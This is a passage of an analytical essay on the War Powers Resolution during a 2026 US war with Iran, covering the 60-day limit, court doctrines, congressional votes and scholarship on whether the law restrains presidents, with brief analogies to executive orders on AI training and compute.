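The two governments signed a memorandum on June 17 to strengthen the ceasefire. After Iran attacked commercial vessels in the strait, US forces began new strikes on July 7. Trump reported the strikes in a letter dated July 10, calling them "defensive" and "limited" (Roll Call, *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran*, 2026). He announced on July 13 that he was reimposing the blockade. According to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026), the letter opened a new 60-day window.

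The table shows the number of days under each reading. The administration has not published a full legal explanation, so its column is based on the two letters. The second count starts on July 9, when the report on the July strikes was due.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Critics' count | Administration's apparent count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Report on the February 28 strikes | Day 0 | Day 0 |
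| April 7 | Ceasefire | Day 36 | Day 36, count ends |
| April 13 | Blockade begins | Day 42 | No count |
| April 19 | US destroyer fires on the *Touska* | Day 48 | No count |
| May 1 | Letter declaring hostilities "terminated" | Day 60, limit reached | No count |
| July 9 | Report due on the July 7 strikes | Day 129 | Day 0 of a new count |
| September 7 | Second limit, if the July count kept running | Day 189 | Day 60 |

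The strikes Trump reported in June would have had counts of their own on the administration's reading, each ending when the shooting did.

The deadline depends on whether the ceasefire ended the 60-day count or only paused it, which Hegseth left open. A paused count would have had 24 days left, so it would have run out on May 13 if it resumed with the shots at the *Touska*, or on July 31 if it resumed with the July 7 strikes. By writing "terminated", Trump claimed the reading that gives a president more time, in which new fighting starts a new 60-day count.

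The administration could avoid even the second limit. Hurowitz (2026) reports in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* that the two sides exchanged fire around August 31 for the first time in a month, while the blockade continued. The administration could say that the July hostilities had also ended, and that the new exchange started a new count that would run until about the beginning of November. By the critics' count, the war had been unlawful under the War Powers Resolution since the spring.

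### Wrong, or wrong but not crazy?

The critics can make their case without the drafters' broad definition of hostilities. Even under the narrow definition, Trump's statement that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 was misleading, because an American ship had fired at the *Touska*. The statement might still be technically true, since only the American ship is known to have fired. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on May 5 that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire, but Anderson places those attacks in the first two days of Project Freedom, which would be after the letter.

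The imminence clause is a bigger problem for the administration. Under the executive branch's own 1975 definition, a serious risk from hostile fire is enough to make hostilities imminent. American ships were enforcing a blockade within range of Iranian missiles while Trump threatened to resume bombing. On the day he signed the letter, he told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war." In the *Prize Cases*, which arose from the Civil War, the Supreme Court treated the proclamation of a blockade as conclusive evidence of a state of war. President Kennedy called his 1962 blockade of Cuba a "quarantine" partly because "blockade" implied war. Section 5(b) also requires a president to end the use of the forces, and a blockade is a use of them.

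Goldsmith reaches the same legal conclusion in Executive Functions but is less surprised by it. He thinks a genuine ceasefire could stop the 60-day count, either by closing a distinct episode, as Reagan claimed to do in the Gulf, or by bringing the fighting below the threshold Obama set in Libya. He would have seen no violation if the April ceasefire had been a peace agreement followed by withdrawals. He rejects the argument for Iran because hostilities remained at least imminent, and he notes that the administration had not filed the separate reports that the episodes theory requires.

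The administration began filing reports in June. This fixed the procedural problem but did little to show that a new war had begun, since Roll Call describes forces trading fire on and off for months. On July 10, the date of his new report, Trump announced that the ceasefire was "OVER", which suggests that the earlier war was resuming. Goldsmith's account is still the more useful one for anyone drafting a law, because government lawyers work from past practice as well as the 1973 text. A reading that looks outlandish based on the text alone looks like a modest extension of what Reagan and Obama did.

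### Why courts have not settled it

No court has enforced the War Powers Resolution. Judges have dismissed lawsuits over the 60-day limit on three main grounds, without deciding whether the president broke the law.

The political question doctrine keeps courts out of matters that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches, or for which judges have no workable legal standard. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the doctrine covers war powers, but several lower courts have applied it. Under the ripeness doctrine, a court may decline a dispute that has not fully developed. These two grounds tend to merge in war powers cases because judges have wanted a "constitutional impasse" in which Congress as a body, not just some of its members, opposes the president. Anderson quotes one judge's view that if Congress "chooses not to confront the President," the courts need not do so.

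In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court made the political question doctrine harder to invoke. The parents of an American born in Jerusalem wanted his passport to list Israel as his birthplace. A statute allowed this, but the State Department refused. The Court held that judges must decide whether the executive has violated a statute and whether that statute is constitutional, even in foreign affairs. Whether a president has exceeded the 60-day limit seems to be a question of that kind. In the Brookings discussion, Bridgeman adds that a court would not have to define hostilities in the Iran case, because Trump conceded the date they began. But even after *Zivotofsky*, a federal judge in Washington treated a soldier's challenge to the campaign against the Islamic State as a political question in 2016.

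A plaintiff must still have standing, meaning a concrete personal injury that a court could remedy, and *Zivotofsky* did not change that requirement. More than 30 members of Congress sued Clinton over Kosovo, and a federal appeals court ruled in early 2000 that they lacked standing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act's constitutionality*. Under the Supreme Court's *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), individual legislators generally cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole.

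A chamber suing as an institution would have a better claim to standing. In July 2026, Representatives Gregory Meeks and John Larson proposed requiring the Speaker of the House to sue to enforce the June resolution against the Iran war, partly to overcome the standing problem (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Drops Resolution Compelling Speaker Johnson*, 2026). Their proposal would need a majority in the House, whose Speaker supports the president.

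Service members probably have the strongest claim to standing, since an unlawful war puts their lives at risk. Courts regularly accepted their standing during the Vietnam War, and one did so again before the Gulf War. The soldier who sued in 2016 lacked standing only because he declined to base his case on the danger to himself. But the military can end such a case by reassigning the plaintiff, and suing could hurt a professional soldier's career. Anderson suggests that states might sue instead. California and Virginia, for example, may have to refund tuition at state universities when students leave for active duty. The owner of a captured ship could also bring a case much like the *Prize Cases* if the government asked a US court for title to the vessel. Finucane notes that the government has so far avoided giving owners that opportunity.

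NIAC Action, an advocacy group for Iranian Americans, sued in federal court in Washington on September 24, 2026. It asked a judge to declare the Iran war illegal under the Constitution's clause giving Congress the power to declare war, Hurowitz reports. Relying on the Constitution weakens its case, because *Zivotofsky* is most helpful to a plaintiff who relies on a statute. An advocacy group's opposition to a war is also a weak basis for standing. Common Dreams' *In 'Pioneering' Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026) reported on December 4 that the National Iranian American Council and eight Iranians who had lost relatives in the war were asking a federal court to rule that Trump had violated the Constitution. A death in the family is a far more concrete injury, though a judge could still find the case too political to decide.

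Plaintiffs can cite the June resolution as proof of an impasse. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* argues that the resolution put Trump's authority at its "lowest ebb", Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 phrase for a president acting against the will of Congress. The government can reply that the Senate rejected a binding measure the day after that resolution, and that it rejected another concurrent resolution by 49 to 50 on the day NIAC Action sued.

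### A trigger interpreted by the party it binds

Courts usually settle the meaning of vague words in statutes over time, but the executive branch has done nearly all the interpreting of "hostilities." Its lawyers have had little reason to choose a reading that would end an operation the president wanted to continue, and later administrations can build on their readings. Nobody overruled the argument about Libya, so officials could adapt it for the boat strikes. Biden and then Trump could likewise reuse Reagan's argument that incidents were separate.

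A definition of hostilities in the statute would help, but the Iran case suggests that it would not be enough. The executive branch had its own written definition of imminent hostilities, and the blockade seems clearly to meet it, but Trump declared hostilities over. It matters at least as much who applies the definition and what happens while people argue about it.

Suppose Congress allowed a president to halt the training of an AI model for 60 days in an "emergency". Officials could lift the order on day 59 and issue another the next day, citing a new threat. They could also declare the emergency over but informally ask the company to keep training paused, and it might agree in order to keep its government contracts. Congress could prevent the first tactic by counting every day under any such order toward a single limit. The second would be harder to stop because the company would have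 to be willing to complain. A company under a formal order to stop its own work could at least show a court easily that the order had injured it, which has usually been harder for opponents of a war.

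## Why do votes to stop a president so rarely bind?

Judges have left enforcement of the 60-day limit to Congress and the president, so members of Congress who want to stop a war have mostly had to vote against it. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in an immigration case, they have had to choose between a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and a concurrent resolution, which probably isn't binding.

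### INS v. Chadha

Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation after finding that it would cause him extreme hardship. The immigration statute required the attorney general to report such suspensions to Congress, and it let either chamber cancel one by passing a resolution on its own. In December 1975 the House canceled six of about 340 suspensions, including Chadha's, without debate or a recorded vote. The Senate and the president took no part.

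The Supreme Court ruled for Chadha by 7 to 2 on June 23, 1983. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, since Chadha could stay in the country before the vote and had to leave after it. Congress can do that only by making a law, and the Constitution provides one way to make a law, which the Court described as "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President" (quoted in Anderson 2026, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*).

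The House had vetoed Chadha's suspension of deportation without involving the Senate or the president. Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution requires both chambers to agree, but it also leaves out the president. In his dissent, Justice Byron White listed the War Powers Resolution among the laws the ruling put at risk.

Some members of Congress still defend section 5(c). Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, told the House in July 2026 that courts had never struck down a concurrent resolution passed by both chambers, "certainly not in the war powers context" (Congressional Record, 2026). He is right that no court has ruled on section 5(c). But two weeks after *Chadha*, the Supreme Court affirmed, without an opinion, a decision striking down a two-chamber veto over Federal Trade Commission rules, which is hard to reconcile with his broader claim.

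A better defense of section 5(c) is that *Chadha* concerned a power Congress had given to the executive by statute and then tried to take back. Congress never gave the president a power to fight unauthorized wars, so a vote ordering withdrawal would take nothing back. Anderson notes that some scholars read the decision narrowly but reports that most lawyers think section 5(c) is probably unconstitutional.

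With every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators could have ordered a withdrawal under the 1973 design. A joint resolution can pass with the same majorities, but overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators.

### A fast track in only one chamber

Later in 1983, Congress compromised by creating a fast track for joint resolutions in the Senate only. The Senate was more eager than the House to replace the lost power.

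The Congressional Research Service describes the Senate's procedure. A senator introduces a joint resolution to remove forces from unauthorized hostilities, and the Foreign Relations Committee has ten days to report it. After that, any supporter can move to discharge the committee, which would take the measure away from it. That motion gets one hour of debate. If it succeeds, any senator can move to take up the measure, and the Senate votes on that motion immediately. Debate on the measure itself is limited to ten hours.

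These limits are valuable because the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate, which lets a large minority block most bills. Under the expedited procedure, a simple majority is enough at every step until the president vetoes the measure. The procedure also limits debate on the veto to 20 hours, but it cannot lower the two-thirds vote the Constitution requires to override it.

In the House, the same joint resolution has no special status. Its supporters need either the cooperation of the committee chair, the Rules Committee and the Speaker, or 218 signatures on a petition to bring it to the floor. Members of the House can force a vote only on a concurrent resolution, the kind of measure that *Chadha* undermined. Opponents of a war have therefore usually pushed binding measures in the Senate and non-binding ones in the House, so majorities in both chambers can vote against the same war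 without passing the same text.

### Yemen, Iran and Venezuela

Two joint resolutions to remove US forces from hostilities have passed both chambers, and President Trump vetoed both during his first term. The first concerned the war in Yemen, where the United States was assisting a Saudi-led coalition. The Senate passed it by 54 to 46 in March 2019 and the House by 247 to 175 in April. The Senate then voted 53 to 45 to override the veto, which was 13 votes short of the required two-thirds.

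The second measure followed the US strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. The Senate passed it by 55 to 45 and the House by 227 to 186. The Senate then voted 49 to 44 to override the president's veto, again 13 votes short of the required two-thirds. Democrats controlled the House in both years, so its leaders were willing to schedule the votes. In the Republican-controlled Senate, seven Republicans voted for the Yemen measure and eight for the Iran one.

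In January 2026 the Senate killed a joint resolution on Venezuela before it could reach the president for a signature or veto. Days after US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, five Republican senators had joined the Democrats in voting 52 to 47 to advance it. Trump publicly attacked the five, and the following week two of them, Josh Hawley and Todd Young, switched sides. Republicans then moved to dismiss the measure, arguing that it did not qualify for the expedited procedure because US forces were no longer fighting in Venezuela. The Senate split evenly, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie in favor of dismissal, according to *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*. Later that month a concurrent resolution on Venezuela failed in the House on a tie of 215 to 215.

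The grounds for dismissal matter to anyone who wants to copy this procedure, because it covers only forces engaged in hostilities. If a majority decides that there are no hostilities, the president's allies in the Senate can avoid a recorded vote on the merits. Presidents have also interpreted "hostilities" to escape the 60-day limit.

A law on AI could have the same weakness. Suppose it gave members a fast vote on any compute directive "in effect". An agency could suspend a directive just before the vote and reissue it afterwards. Congress could avoid this by giving members the right to a vote once the agency issues a directive, which is a matter of record. That right would last for a fixed period, even if the agency withdrew the directive.

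### The Iran votes of 2026

By November 19, Congress had voted on the Iran war 21 times (15 in the Senate and six in the House), according to a New York Times count reported in Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026). Twelve of those votes appear below, including every one in which a measure passed and the latest defeat.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For–against | Measure | Outcome |
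|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | House | 213–214 | Concurrent resolution | Failed |
| April 30 | Senate | 47–50 | Joint resolution | Failed |
| May 19 | Senate | 50–47 | Joint resolution, motion to discharge | Succeeded |
| June 3 | House | 215–208 | Concurrent resolution 86 | Passed |
| June 16 | Senate | 47–48 | Joint resolution, motion to discharge | Failed |
| June 23 | Senate | 50–48 | Concurrent resolution 86 | Passed, completing approval by both chambers |
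| June 24 | Senate | 47–50 | Joint resolution discharged in May, motion to take it up | Failed |
| July 23 | House | 214–208 | Concurrent resolution 89 | Passed |
| July 23 | Senate | 47–49 | Joint resolution | Failed |
| September 15 | House | 220–204 | Concurrent resolution 93 | Passed |
| September 24 | Senate | 49–50 | Concurrent resolution 89 | Failed |
| November 19 | Senate | 48–51 | Concurrent resolution 93 | Failed |

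The vote of June 23 fell 43 years to the day after *Chadha*. It was the first time both chambers had used section 5(c) to pass a concurrent resolution directing a president to remove forces from hostilities, as the campaign group Win Without War noted in *Congress Votes* (2026). A Reuters report, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026), called it the first time both had passed any resolution to do this, which overlooks the joint resolutions of 2019 and 2020.

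The House had passed three such resolutions before, on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020. None got out of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, even though the War Powers Resolution gives the committee only 15 days to report them. According to Anderson, the apparent reasons were that Congress passed a limited authorization for Somalia the day after the House vote, and that the other two resolutions used verbs other than "remove", the word in section 5(c). The drafters of the 2026 resolution closely copied the statute's wording, so the committee could not use that excuse again.

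A White House official said on the day of the vote that the measure had no force of law. The official added that there was nothing for the president to do because hostilities had ended with the April ceasefire, ABC News reported. Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless." Senator James Risch, the Republican who managed the opposition, had told colleagues that morning that the resolution would "have no effect", according to the Congressional Record. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, said in July that it "has the force of law." US forces began new strikes on Iran two weeks after the vote.

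The White House also attributed the result to the absence of two Republican senators, Mitch McConnell and Dave McCormick. If both had attended and voted no, the vote would have been 50 to 50, and a measure fails on a tie. But absences had also helped the president's side in earlier votes. The Washington Examiner's *Senate rebukes Trump on Iran war with symbolic resolution* (2026) credited the resolution's success to Michael Bennet, a Democrat who had missed those votes while campaigning for governor of Colorado.

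Congress never had to attempt an override in June, but support in both chambers was well below the two-thirds an override requires. In the House, 423 representatives voted on June 3, so an override would have needed 282 votes. The resolution got 215, which was 67 short. In the Senate, 98 senators voted on June 23, so an override would have needed 66 votes. The resolution got 50, which was 16 short. Even the House's best result, 220 votes on September 15, was 63 short.

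The same arithmetic applies when Congress tries to block an arms sale or end a national emergency by joint resolution, and would apply to an AI statute that relied on a joint resolution of disapproval.

### How leaders delay a vote

Expedited procedures have often failed to stop House leaders from controlling the timing of votes, partly because each chamber can change its own rules by majority vote, even when a statute sets them.

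In May 2026 Republican leaders in the House postponed the vote on the Iran resolution when it seemed likely to pass. LegiScan's *US HCR86* records the steps. After the debate on May 20, the presiding officer held a voice vote and ruled that the noes had won. Meeks demanded a recorded vote, which the presiding officer postponed. On June 2 a Republican asked to delay the vote one more day, and no one objected. The resolution still passed on June 3, two weeks after the debate.

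The Congressional Research Service describes stronger measures taken by the House. In 2018 the House suspended the expedited procedure for Yemen through a rule written mainly to set the terms of debate on a farm bill. At the start of 2025 it decided that periods when members work in their districts would no longer count toward the deadlines for concurrent resolutions, so leaders can lengthen the 15-day committee period by sending members home.

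Opponents can also spoil a measure by adding to it. In 2019 the House amended a joint resolution on Yemen to include language condemning anti-Semitism, which few members wanted to vote against. The Senate parliamentarian reportedly found that the measure had lost its expedited status because the addition had too little to do with its subject. The Senate had to start again with its own resolution, which Trump later vetoed.

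In the Senate, leaders have more often influenced when a vote happens. Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Thursday, June 18, 2026* (2026) records an agreement that let the majority leader, John Thune, choose when the Senate would take up the House's resolution, with the minority leader's consent and no later than June 25. Choosing the date did not guarantee the result, because Thune still lost the vote on June 23, with two of his members absent.

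The next day Thune himself moved to take up the binding joint resolution, although he opposed it. McCormick had returned and Bennet was away again. The Congressional Record shows that two Republicans who had supported the concurrent resolution also changed their votes, with Bill Cassidy voting no and Rand Paul voting "present". The motion failed by 47 to 50. Attendance alone would have been enough to defeat it, because if Cassidy and Paul had voted as they had the day before, the motion would still have failed in a 49–49 tie. Their changed votes could suggest that some senators preferred a nonbinding rebuke to a binding order.

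The law gives each chamber 18 days to deal with a concurrent resolution, 15 in committee and three on the floor. The Senate took 20 days to vote on the first Iran resolution it received from the House, and about nine weeks each for the second and third. Some of that time may have suited the sponsors, who wanted to spread out their votes to keep the war in the news, so not all of it was obstruction. But when deadlines can pass without consequence, members have little assurance of a timely vote. Anderson blames the passive wording of the 1973 clause, under which a resolution "shall be reported" but no particular senator has a right to act if the committee fails to report it. The 1983 procedure does give senators that right.

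### Party and conviction

When members finally vote, the result usually depends on party. On November 19, 50 of the 53 Republican senators voted against ending the Iran war, while every Democrat and independent who voted, except John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, supported ending it, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

Republicans had lost control of both chambers in the November 3 elections, partly because of the war. In June, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that only one in four Americans thought the war had been worth its costs. Yet the resolution did slightly worse in November than in September. IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026) reported that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who had first voted to end the war in September, voted against the new measure.

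Senators may also oppose these resolutions for reasons other than loyalty. Risch argued that passing the June resolution would make Iran's negotiators "walk away" because they would no longer fear a renewed attack. In July, after the fighting had resumed, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that forcing a withdrawal would damage American credibility, according to CNBC's *Congress splits on war powers resolutions to force Trump to abandon Iran war* (2026). A senator could sincerely hold either view, and both become more persuasive once a war is under way. A president who acts before asking Congress therefore makes its decision harder, since members must weigh the harm that stopping the war could do as well as whether it should have started.

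But the party pattern is strong enough to make an override very unlikely while the president keeps his own party's support. Democrats and independents held 47 Senate seats in 2026, so even if all of them had voted to override, they would have needed 20 Republicans in a full Senate. Four Republicans joined them on June 23, and four did on September 24.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will then be able to bring a joint resolution to the House floor without a petition, so Congress could send Trump a binding measure, though he could still veto it. Senator Tim Kaine, the Virginia Democrat who led many of the Senate efforts, said the new majority would explore "every possible additional tool", and some Democrats have begun to use spending bills.

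### What a non-binding vote can still do

Anderson argues that the June resolution may have legal effects even if it is not law. Executive branch lawyers base the president's power to use limited force abroad partly on two centuries of presidents doing so while Congress acquiesced. They have cited resolutions approving military action as evidence, so Anderson reasons that it would be inconsistent for them to treat a resolution as irrelevant when Congress objects.

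Such a vote is also evidence of the "constitutional impasse" that judges have wanted before hearing a war powers case. The idea comes from *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), in which members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan. Justice Lewis Powell thought the dispute was not ready for a court because the Senate had not voted on a resolution objecting to the decision. Anderson thinks judges might give more weight to a concurrent resolution passed by both chambers than to a vetoed joint resolution, because the concurrent resolution has completed its passage through Congress and the vetoed one has failed.

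The later defeats in the Senate weaken this argument, but they did not repeal the June resolution, and Kaine reminded the Senate in November that the president had not complied with it. Neither side can be sure which votes a court would count.

Congress could have made the resolution more useful. Anderson points out that the two chambers can do some things together without making law, and could have used a concurrent resolution to authorize a lawsuit in the name of Congress or to guarantee a later vote on withdrawal as an amendment to the annual defense bill. He cautions that the Senate might have ruled such additions out of order. Senators never tested the idea because the agreement that brought the June resolution to the floor provided for "debate only".

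Repeated votes did change some minds. Seven joint resolutions on Iran failed in the Senate before one advanced in May, and Anderson credits the votes and the war's growing unpopularity with persuading more members to oppose it openly. The Yemen votes had a more tangible result. Congress could not override Trump's veto, but the same coalition later added limits on some US activities in Yemen to annual defense legislation, which Trump signed because he needed the rest of the bill.

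## Does the law restrain presidents even when nobody enforces it?

No court has enforced the 60-day limit, and Congress has never overridden a veto to end a war. Anderson thinks the War Powers Resolution restrains presidents anyway. He argues that they shape their operations so that they can plausibly claim to be obeying it, which rules out some wars they might otherwise fight. His argument is hard to test because the best evidence would be wars that never happened.

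### Anderson's case

In 2023 Anderson pointed out that Congress authorized the three largest American wars since 1973: the Gulf War of 1991, the war that began in Afghanistan in 2001, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. When presidents overthrew governments on their own authority, in Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, they finished within the 60 to 90 days the law allows.

The Iraq case suggests that the law may restrain presidents even when nobody enforces it. Government lawyers wrote in 2002 that President George W. Bush could invade without Congress's approval. They expected lawsuits if he ignored the War Powers Resolution, but thought a court was unlikely to rule on the merits. Bush still asked Congress for a vote.

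In May 2026 Anderson called this behavior "conspicuous compliance". Presidents interpret the law in their own favor, but they also change the pace and scale of their operations to make that interpretation plausible. They do this partly because they run a small risk of losing in court. A long war also makes them depend on Congress for money and defense legislation, and members who think a president has broken the law may attach conditions.

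The president's own party matters most here. Anderson argues that a breach of the 60-day limit gives its members a "neutral, institutional justification" for opposing a war. A Republican can say that the deadline has passed without saying that Trump was wrong to attack Iran. Senator Susan Collins of Maine did roughly this on April 30, the day before the deadline. After voting against earlier measures to end the war, she cited the limit when she became the second Republican senator to support one.

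Other Republicans used the deadline to propose terms. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska wanted to authorize some further use of force but require measures of success and criteria for withdrawal. Senate leaders refused to expedite her proposal because the War Powers Resolution allows this only for authorizations introduced at least 30 days before the deadline. In the House, Tom Barrett of Michigan proposed restricting ground troops and ending combat before August. Neither plan stopped the war, but in both cases members of the president's party treated the deadline as a point when he owed Congress something.

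### Does the claim survive the Iran war?

Anderson argued in 2023 that, since the law passed, the United States had not entered a major armed conflict without authorization from Congress. Anderson also made the narrower claim that no president had clearly kept ground troops in sustained combat beyond the law's time limit without authorization.

The broad claim no longer holds on any ordinary meaning of "major". Trump called the attack on Iran "major combat operations", and its first four days cost an estimated $11 billion, according to Just Security's *Iran, War Powers, and the Power of the Purse* (2026). Congress never authorized the war. *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson 2026) described the administration as still pursuing it on November 24, which was day 267 by the critics' count and more than four times the 60-day limit.

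The narrow claim still holds, because Trump fought from the air and the sea. Some of his supporters in Congress also treated ground troops differently. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said in March that "ground troops will require congressional authorization." If other Republicans meant this too, a president considering an invasion of Iran would have had to expect much more resistance than he met over bombing. But a limit on ground wars alone does not cover most of what the United States did to Iran.

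It is less clear whether the law changed how Trump fought. The heaviest bombing stopped on day 36, well before the deadline. His operations after the deadline seem to have been smaller, which fits Anderson's account. But Trump also faced rising gasoline prices and a dwindling stock of interceptor missiles, and he reportedly suspended Project Freedom in May because foreign diplomats asked him to. Any of these could have led to the same restraint without the War Powers Resolution.

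The law's effect is easier to see in what officials said around the sixtieth day. Gasoline prices do not explain why a president would declare on May 1 in particular that hostilities have "terminated". Obama's lawyers produced their theory about Libya as the sixty-day deadline approached. The limit evidently forces an administration to explain itself on a particular date, and it gave Collins a date on which to change her vote. This effect is real but much weaker than ending a war.

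### Presidents also want someone to share the blame

Another explanation for the authorized wars is that presidents wanted Congress to share the blame if a war went badly. *Accountability Without Deliberation?* (Kriner 2015) argues that this is why presidents ask for authorization while insisting they do not need it. Members who voted for a war find it awkward to attack it later, as John Kerry and Hillary Clinton discovered when they ran for president after voting for the Iraq war.

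Lyndon Johnson followed this reasoning in 1964, nine years before the War Powers Resolution. He wanted Congress "in on the takeoff" in Vietnam so that it would share responsibility for any "crash landing". *War and Responsibility* (Hulme, 2025) finds that no president has started a full-scale war alone since Truman went into Korea in 1950. If the pattern began then, the 1973 law cannot have created it but may have strengthened it.

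Hulme sets out the reasoning in a formal model. He deliberately assumes that the War Powers Resolution is irrelevant, that courts stay away and that Congress cannot stop the president. A president acting alone chooses an amount of force *f* to use against an adversary of strength *t*. The chance of victory is *p* = *f* / (*f* + *t*), and the president's expected payoff from fighting is:

*p* − *sf* − (1 − *p*) × *kf* / β

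The first term is the chance of winning, with the prize valued at 1. The second is the cost of fighting, where *s* measures the president's sensitivity to that cost. The third is the expected political penalty for losing, which grows with the force used and shrinks as β, congressional support for the operation, rises; *k* scales the penalty. Hulme assumes that the third term disappears if Congress formally authorizes the war.

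With the illustrative values *t* = 1, *s* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5, the president's best choice is about 2.16 units of force with formal authorization. If the president acts alone, the best choice is 1.74 units when β is 2 and 1.24 when β is 1. If β is below about 0.56, the president does best not to fight at all. Congress therefore restrains this president without passing or enforcing anything. The restraint is strongest when the president acts alone, because nobody else will share the penalty.

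Hulme then measured what members of Congress said in tens of thousands of floor speeches during nearly 200 crises since the Second World War. Presidents who used force without formal approval from Congress nearly always had informal support there. The exceptions were isolated strikes and noncombat deployments that put few American lives at risk. This evidence suggests that most members wanted many of the unilateral operations that look like defiance of Congress, but preferred not to vote for them.

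Iran fits the theory only in part. When Trump began the war, he had the support of nearly all Republicans, who held both chambers, so he was not acting against the majority. But Hulme also expects members to avoid going on record, and *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, observes that nearly half of Congress voted in the first week to make Trump seek authorization. Those members wanted a vote on the war. Trump also kept fighting after his informal support fell below a majority, when the theory predicts he would hold back.

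### What the statistics measure

In a 2005 article, the political scientists William Howell and Jon Pevehouse counted American uses of force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000 and compared the counts with the strength of the president's party in Congress. Presidents ordered fewer major uses of force when their party was weaker, but the partisan balance made no detectable difference to minor ones.

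Counting only the times a president used force creates a selection problem. Suppose a president wants to intervene in ten crises, and Congress would fiercely oppose six of the interventions. If he drops those six and carries out the other four without Congress's approval, the record shows four unilateral operations and no successful resistance. A reader would conclude that Congress had no influence, though it had prevented more than half of the interventions.

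In *While Dangers Gather* (2007), Howell and Pevehouse addressed part of this problem by assembling thousands of foreign events that might have drawn a military response and checking which ones did. Presidents responded with force less readily when the opposing party was strong in Congress, especially where the deployment would have been large and the place was less strategically important. This method captures many of the missing cases but not all, because a foreign government that expects a divided Washington may behave differently, changing which crises occur.

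Individual cases of restraint are rare and ambiguous. In 2013 President Obama was preparing to strike Syria over its use of chemical weapons when he asked Congress for authorization. Support was weak, and he never ordered the strikes. Many observers attribute this to the political risk of acting without Congress, but Russia had also proposed a deal to remove the weapons, which gave Obama another reason to hold off.

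Kriner's *After the Rubicon* (2010) examined whether Congress affects military operations that are already under way. It compared how long interventions lasted with the bills members introduced to restrict operations and the hearings they held on presidential misconduct of them, which filled hundreds of days between 1945 and 2004. Formal legislative challenges and investigations were associated with shorter interventions, even though hardly any of the bills became binding law. Kriner argues that these challenges and investigations make it politically harder to continue. He later cited a September 2013 poll in which 61 percent of Americans wanted Congress to have the final say on striking Syria and 30 percent wanted Obama to have it, so the public is receptive when a member accuses a president of bypassing Congress.

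Cause and effect are hard to separate here too. Kriner himself notes that members attack a president more when public opinion turns or the fighting goes badly, and a president may cut an operation short for the same reasons. *Should I Stay or Should I Go Now?*, Koch and Sullivan's study of 47 British, French and American interventions, suggests that political pressure affects leaders differently. It found that as a leader's approval fell, left-leaning governments became more likely to bring troops home, while right-leaning ones tended to fight on. Trump's conduct in 2026 looks like that of the right-leaning governments.

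None of these studies isolates the effect of the War Powers Resolution. Howell and Pevehouse measured party strength, Kriner measured bills and hearings, and both used data starting almost three decades before the law. Their results are good evidence that Congress restrains presidents, but much weaker evidence that this statute does.

### Two kinds of skeptic

Harold Koh's *Why the President (Almost) Always Wins in Foreign Affairs* (1988) is the classic legal account of presidential dominance. Koh, who later defended Obama's reading of "hostilities" in the Libya case, argued that three habits reinforce one another. Presidents take the initiative because they can act quickly and are held responsible for the country's security. Congress usually goes along because it lacks political will, drafts laws with loopholes, and has no effective tools to enforce them. Courts then refuse to hear the challenge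 or rule for the president. Each victory becomes a precedent that the next president's lawyers can cite.

The Iran war fits this description closely. Senate Majority Leader John Thune defended the first strikes as consistent with what previous administrations had done. Koh's own work on Libya had become one of those precedents. Koh nevertheless thought in 1988 that legislation could help, and he wanted Congress to write a better framework law with fewer gaps and a larger role for the courts.

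Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, have less faith in statutes but are also less worried about presidents. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011) they argue that the framework laws of the 1970s, including the War Powers Resolution, failed because Congress and the courts in a modern government have less information than the executive and move more slowly, so in a crisis they hand over power or stand aside. They think better drafting would not change that. But a president still needs public trust, and he must win elections or help his party win them. Posner and Vermeule think these pressures provide most of the restraint that people credit to law, and that presidents often limit their own power to show that they can be trusted.

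Most of the statistical evidence is compatible with their view. The Iran war fits it less well, because public opinion did not stop the war either. The war was already unpopular when US forces began new strikes in July. Political restraint is weaker on a second-term president because he cannot run again, just as legal restraint is weaker when the law is interpreted generously.

Anderson's position also overlaps with theirs more than the labels suggest. He claims that the statute makes political opposition easier to organize, not that it works by itself. It helps opponents by setting a date and supplying an argument that does not depend on party. Collins's vote and the behavior of administrations around the deadline both support this claim. Presidents' habit of seeking authorization for big wars supports it less, because Johnson and other presidents did so before the law existed.

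Political restraint on executive decisions about AI would depend heavily on whether anyone opposed them. It worked in war because voters noticed casualties and prices and could connect them to a president's decision. If an agency loosens a chip export rule, the harm may appear years later in another country's weapons program, and few voters would trace it back to the rule. An order to halt the training of a model would at least anger the company training it. A statute that relies on public blame would therefore be better at restraining a visible order, such as a halt to training, than a loosened rule that few people notice.

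### What refusing money can do

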